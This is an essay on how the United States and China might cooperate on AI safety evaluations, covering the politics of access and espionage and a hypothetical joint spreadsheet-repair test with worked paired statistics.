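Rival countries can begin technical cooperation with work that is less dangerous than their most sensitive tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, considers whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that these risks vary by area, and that shared protocols and research on verification, meaning ways to check that a country is keeping an agreement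 about AI, may be suitable for cooperation.

By these criteria, reporting rules are a better subject for a first exchange than elicitation methods, even though differences in elicitation cause many of the discrepancies between scores. If one laboratory shared the agent software that makes a model most effective at hacking, the other could immediately use it for attacks.

Asia Society suggests several layers of cooperation. Expert bodies would exchange technical information about evaluation, and security and diplomatic institutions would supervise them. The governments would add narrow confidence-building measures on risks they both recognise. Asia Society expects this to take at least one to two years. Misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons may be the easiest early subject, since neither government wants such knowledge to reach third parties. Hacking is a harder subject,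 because American officials accuse China of breaking into critical infrastructure and copying American models.

The political case for starting with weapons is stronger than the technical one, because a laboratory would be very reluctant to send a rival its test questions about making a pathogen. The governments could probably discuss which kinds of request a model should refuse, and perhaps how to check that a safeguard works, while each kept its own questions secret, but then neither would know whether the other's questions were any good.

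*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts also see room for cooperation on shared cyber vulnerabilities and crisis management. In these areas, a warning from one side may be enough to start work, because engineers on the other side can check it and fix the software.

### Espionage, competition and global rules

Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it. In Washington, this can sound like a demand for sensitive American technology. According to Asia Society, an American order based on export control law barred foreign nationals from even using Anthropic's finished Fable 5 model, because foreign adversaries might jailbreak it. Chinese officials are suspicious too, because American AI companies work so closely with the US government that they look like part of its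 national security system.

Using open-weight models avoids most of this dispute, but governments worry most about the best closed models, so an exercise with open weights does not address the hardest question about access. A Chinese laboratory might also hesitate to send its transcripts to CAISI, which works closely with the NSA.

Some Americans object that any exchange helps a competitor. Former officials reply in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may well persuade a sceptical member of Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too and may say less in the meetings as a result. A better reply is that each side can choose a subject on which it has little to lose. For example, an American laboratory gives away almost nothing by explaining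 why a mathematics score changed when it raised the limit on answer length.

Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. A technical exchange need not conflict with this position, because a comparison published by two laboratories doesn't bind any company, and NIST's testing guidance is voluntary. Bessent evidently saw no contradiction, since he had announced the exchange of testing practices a few days before. These points will not reassure officials who expect every standard to become a regulation eventually.

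China's position has its own tension between support for multilateral governance and openness to bilateral talks. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in July. In September the foreign ministry said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that it was ready to continue the dialogue with Washington, as Xinhua reported. In November the ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" circles after a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A bilateral exercise would be more consistent with these statements if other countries could read the protocol and repeat the test.

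### An illustration: 400 broken spreadsheets

Neither government has proposed the following exercise, which is only an illustration. Two laboratories give the same open-weight model 400 spreadsheets, each with a planted error that the model has to find and correct before saving the file. The task takes several steps and some tools, so message limits and faults in the agent software can affect the score, as they do in a hacking test. Unlike hacking, the skill has little use outside accounting.

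| Step | Who could do it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Give permission | The Treasury and the Commerce Department; China's commerce ministry and Cyberspace Administration | A trade dispute, or a ministry that says another one is responsible |
| Name the laboratories | CAISI; Shanghai AI Laboratory, with CnAISDA's support | No American director to approve it, or rivalry among Chinese institutes |
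| Choose the model | Both laboratories | Each prefers a model from its own country |
| Agree on the protocol | NIST staff; experts from TC260 and China's electronics standards institute | Arguments over settings, or over whose document to start from |
| Write the tasks | Each laboratory writes half | One side accuses the other of writing unfair tasks |
| Run the tests | Each laboratory on its own computers | Different compressed versions of the model, or faulty software |
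| Exchange results | Both, with Singapore's institute as a neutral recipient | Security officials refuse to release the transcripts |
| Publish the comparison | Both laboratories together | A government dislikes the result or pauses all reports |

The model could be Mistral Large, a French model that the ten-country Network has already used in a joint test. Neither government would have much reason to want it to do well or badly.

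In the protocol, the laboratories agree on the exact model files, the prompt, the temperature, a limit of 50 messages and the rule for marking a corrected file. The model makes five attempts at each spreadsheet, which counts as solved if at least three succeed. Each laboratory writes its own agent software from the written description. Common code would produce closer scores, as the Network's exercises suggest, but would not show whether the description was complete. The laboratories also agree in advance to claim agreement only if the whole margin of error for the difference between their scores lies within 5 percentage points of zero.

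The American laboratory writes 200 spreadsheets in English, the Chinese laboratory writes 200 in Chinese, and both run the test on all 400. Each sends its result for every spreadsheet to Singapore before seeing the other's, so neither can quietly repeat the test if its score looks strange.

Suppose the American laboratory's model solves 248 spreadsheets and the Chinese laboratory's solves 252. The two runs differ on 48 spreadsheets, with 22 solved only in the American run and 26 only in the Chinese run. In a paired analysis, the gap is 1 point, give or take about 3.5. The gap could therefore be as large as 4.5 points but not 5, so the laboratories can claim agreement.

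Now suppose that the results of the two runs again differ on 48 spreadsheets, but the model solved 12 of them only in the American run and 36 only in the Chinese run. The gap is 6 points, give or take about 3.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The laboratories would then read the transcripts for those 48 spreadsheets. If 30 of the 36 solved only in the Chinese run are in Chinese, they would first check whether the American software had garbled the characters. If it had, they could fix the fault, rerun the test and publish both sets of scores, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in their first joint exercise.

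Permission and publication are probably the steps most likely to fail, because they depend on people who have reasons unrelated to the comparison's technical merits for agreeing or refusing. The governments could reduce the risk to publication by promising at the start to publish the comparison whatever it showed. If they refused to take part, a university in each country could do the technical work, because the model and the tasks would be public. That would test the protocol, but not whether the government laboratories were willing to share their records.

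The exercise would also be a weak test of honesty, because neither laboratory would gain anything by lying about spreadsheets. A second round could use two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and one from DeepSeek, on new tasks of the same kind. Each laboratory would then have a reason to favour its own country's model, and the transcripts would show whether it had treated both models alike.
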